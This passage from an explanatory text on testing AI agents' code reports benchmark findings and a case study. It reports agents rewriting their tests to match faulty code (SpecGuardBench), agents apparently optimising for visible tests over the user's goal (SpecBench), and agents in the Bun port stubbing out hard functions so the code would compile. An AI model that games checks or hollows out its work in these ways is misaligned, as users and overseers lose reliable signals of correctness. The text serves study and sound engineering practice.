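An agent that has just written decimal refunds may look at its code and write a test that expects decimals. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tests follow the code when they should follow the requirement. In each of 291 tasks, the agent received a written requirement, a Python project and an existing implementation, but was not told whether the implementation was correct. It had to write checks that would reject any implementation that broke the requirement and accept any that met it. It also had to write the situations in which to run those checks.

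Zhong and colleagues then ran the checks on a faulty version, the correct version and at least one other version that met the requirement. They call a set of checks faithful if it fails the faulty version and passes the others. GLM-5.3 did best, with faithful checks on 62.9% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 61.9%, Claude Opus 5 with 50.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 45.0%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

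Zhong and colleagues deliberately made the faulty versions hard to catch by keeping only those that passed the project's original tests. But agents also rejected acceptable code on 15–27% of tasks, usually because they checked for something that wasn't in the requirement.

On 100 of the tasks, the researchers repeated the experiment and showed the agents the faulty version instead of the correct one.

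| Agent | Faithful, shown correct code | Faithful, shown faulty code | Rejected correct code, shown correct code | Rejected correct code, shown faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 65% | 46% | 4% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 52% | 21% | 4% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 52% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 in OpenCode | 68% | 39% | 0% | 12% |

The instructions told every agent to treat the requirement as the standard, but the code it saw still influenced it strongly. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault on 66% of tasks when it saw the correct code and on 33% when it saw the faulty code. When its checks rejected the code it saw, it usually assumed that the checks were wrong and changed them. GPT-5.6 Sol usually assumed that the code was wrong, so it caught nearly as many faults when it saw the faulty code as when it saw the correct code, but its checks also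 became stricter than the requirement.

These results are a good reason to have the tests written by a session that hasn't seen the new code, as Sion and April did. SpecGuardBench always shows the agent some implementation, so it doesn't measure how much this would help. It also gives the agent a written requirement, whereas nobody has written down the one-customer rule in the refund example.

### What a passing test suite is worth as the project grows

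Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of a program. Agents built 30 programs from written specifications, ranging from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000, going by the size of the researchers' own versions. The visible tests covered one feature at a time. Hidden tests used the same features together, as the specification also required. In a database, for example, the visible tests joined two tables in one query and grouped rows in another, and a hidden test did both at once. The measure is

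gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the model. On programs of under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points. On programs of over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, with a program passing every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap, exceeded by one run in ten, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so size alone poorly predicts the gap for any particular project. Claude Code, running the now superseded Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of 43 to 48 points, depending on the strategy for choosing which version to improve.

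Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap as a measure of how far agents optimise for the tests at the expense of the user's goal. But an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap. Their last experiment suggests that both happen. When they added tests that combine features to the visible set, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to make the features work together but had lacked tests that checked for it. For a C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other programs it hardly changed.

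In the billing program, the tests for refunds and the tests for the monthly report could all pass while the report is wrong for any month with a partial refund. A few tests that use several features together would catch this. The user can also hide some of these tests from the agent and run them at the end, which is a fairer check than the agent's own test report. The hidden tests lose some of that value once the user tells the agent exactly what failed, but Cuadron and Gupta found that agents make some repairs even when told only that something is wrong.

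### A million checks for a rewrite

The port of Bun shows what agents can do when a project already has a thorough set of tests. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), Bun's creator, describes having agents translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5.

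Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of the program. They check only the program's behavior from outside, so the same tests could be used on both versions. On one platform, they make nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and saved the result as a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448. Two other agents reviewed each piece of work in separate sessions and looked only for faults. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors before they started on the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were really running. The agents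 had not deleted or skipped any. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they drifted by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. A compiler accepts an empty function, but a test of what the program does would usually fail. Sumner fixed the problem before it reached such a test, by changing the reviewers' instructions.

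The port introduced 19 known regressions even though every test passed, and all have since been fixed. In one, a line of code ran in the debugging version but not in the version that users receive, which broke part of the development server. In another, an agent had left a temporary value in place, so Bun could track only 270,272 file names instead of 8.4 million. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

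Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the same tests had missed many bugs in the old version, so they can't show that a million new lines are correct. Kelley leads the Zig project and has fallen out with Sumner, but the 19 regressions support the point. The objection is weaker for a translation than it would be for new features, because the aim was to keep Bun's behaviour and reviewers could compare each new file with the old code. The new version also works well enough for wide use. Willison (2026), an independent developer, found the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. This shows that the new version is in production, but not how many faults remain.

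### Projects without such a test suite

In a port, nearly everything the user wants is already visible in the old program, and Bun's tests already covered much of it. A new feature has no old version to copy, and Abenhaïm needed 31 audits partly because no test covered the behaviour he wanted to add.

A team with few tests can record what its program does now before it asks an agent for changes. For the billing program, the agent could write tests for invoice totals, balances and the pages that each of two customers can see. The agent's tendency to copy the code's behaviour into its tests does less harm here, because the purpose is to preserve that behaviour. Somebody should still read the expected results, since the tests will otherwise preserve any existing bugs. The harness can then block the agent from editing these tests, and the instruction file can list which ones to run after each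 kind of change.

For new behaviour, the expected results have to come from someone who knows what the feature is for, but the user doesn't have to write the test code. In TiCoder, an earlier system that Liang and colleagues cite, a model proposed test cases and the user confirmed them before the model wrote the program. After five of these exchanges, the share of programs that were right on the first attempt was 46 percentage points higher. For refunds, the agent might ask the user to confirm that a fully refunded customer owes $0.00 and that Ana can't see Ben's refunds. These questions are easier to answer than how the database should store an amount, and the answers give the agent tests that don't depend on its own guess.
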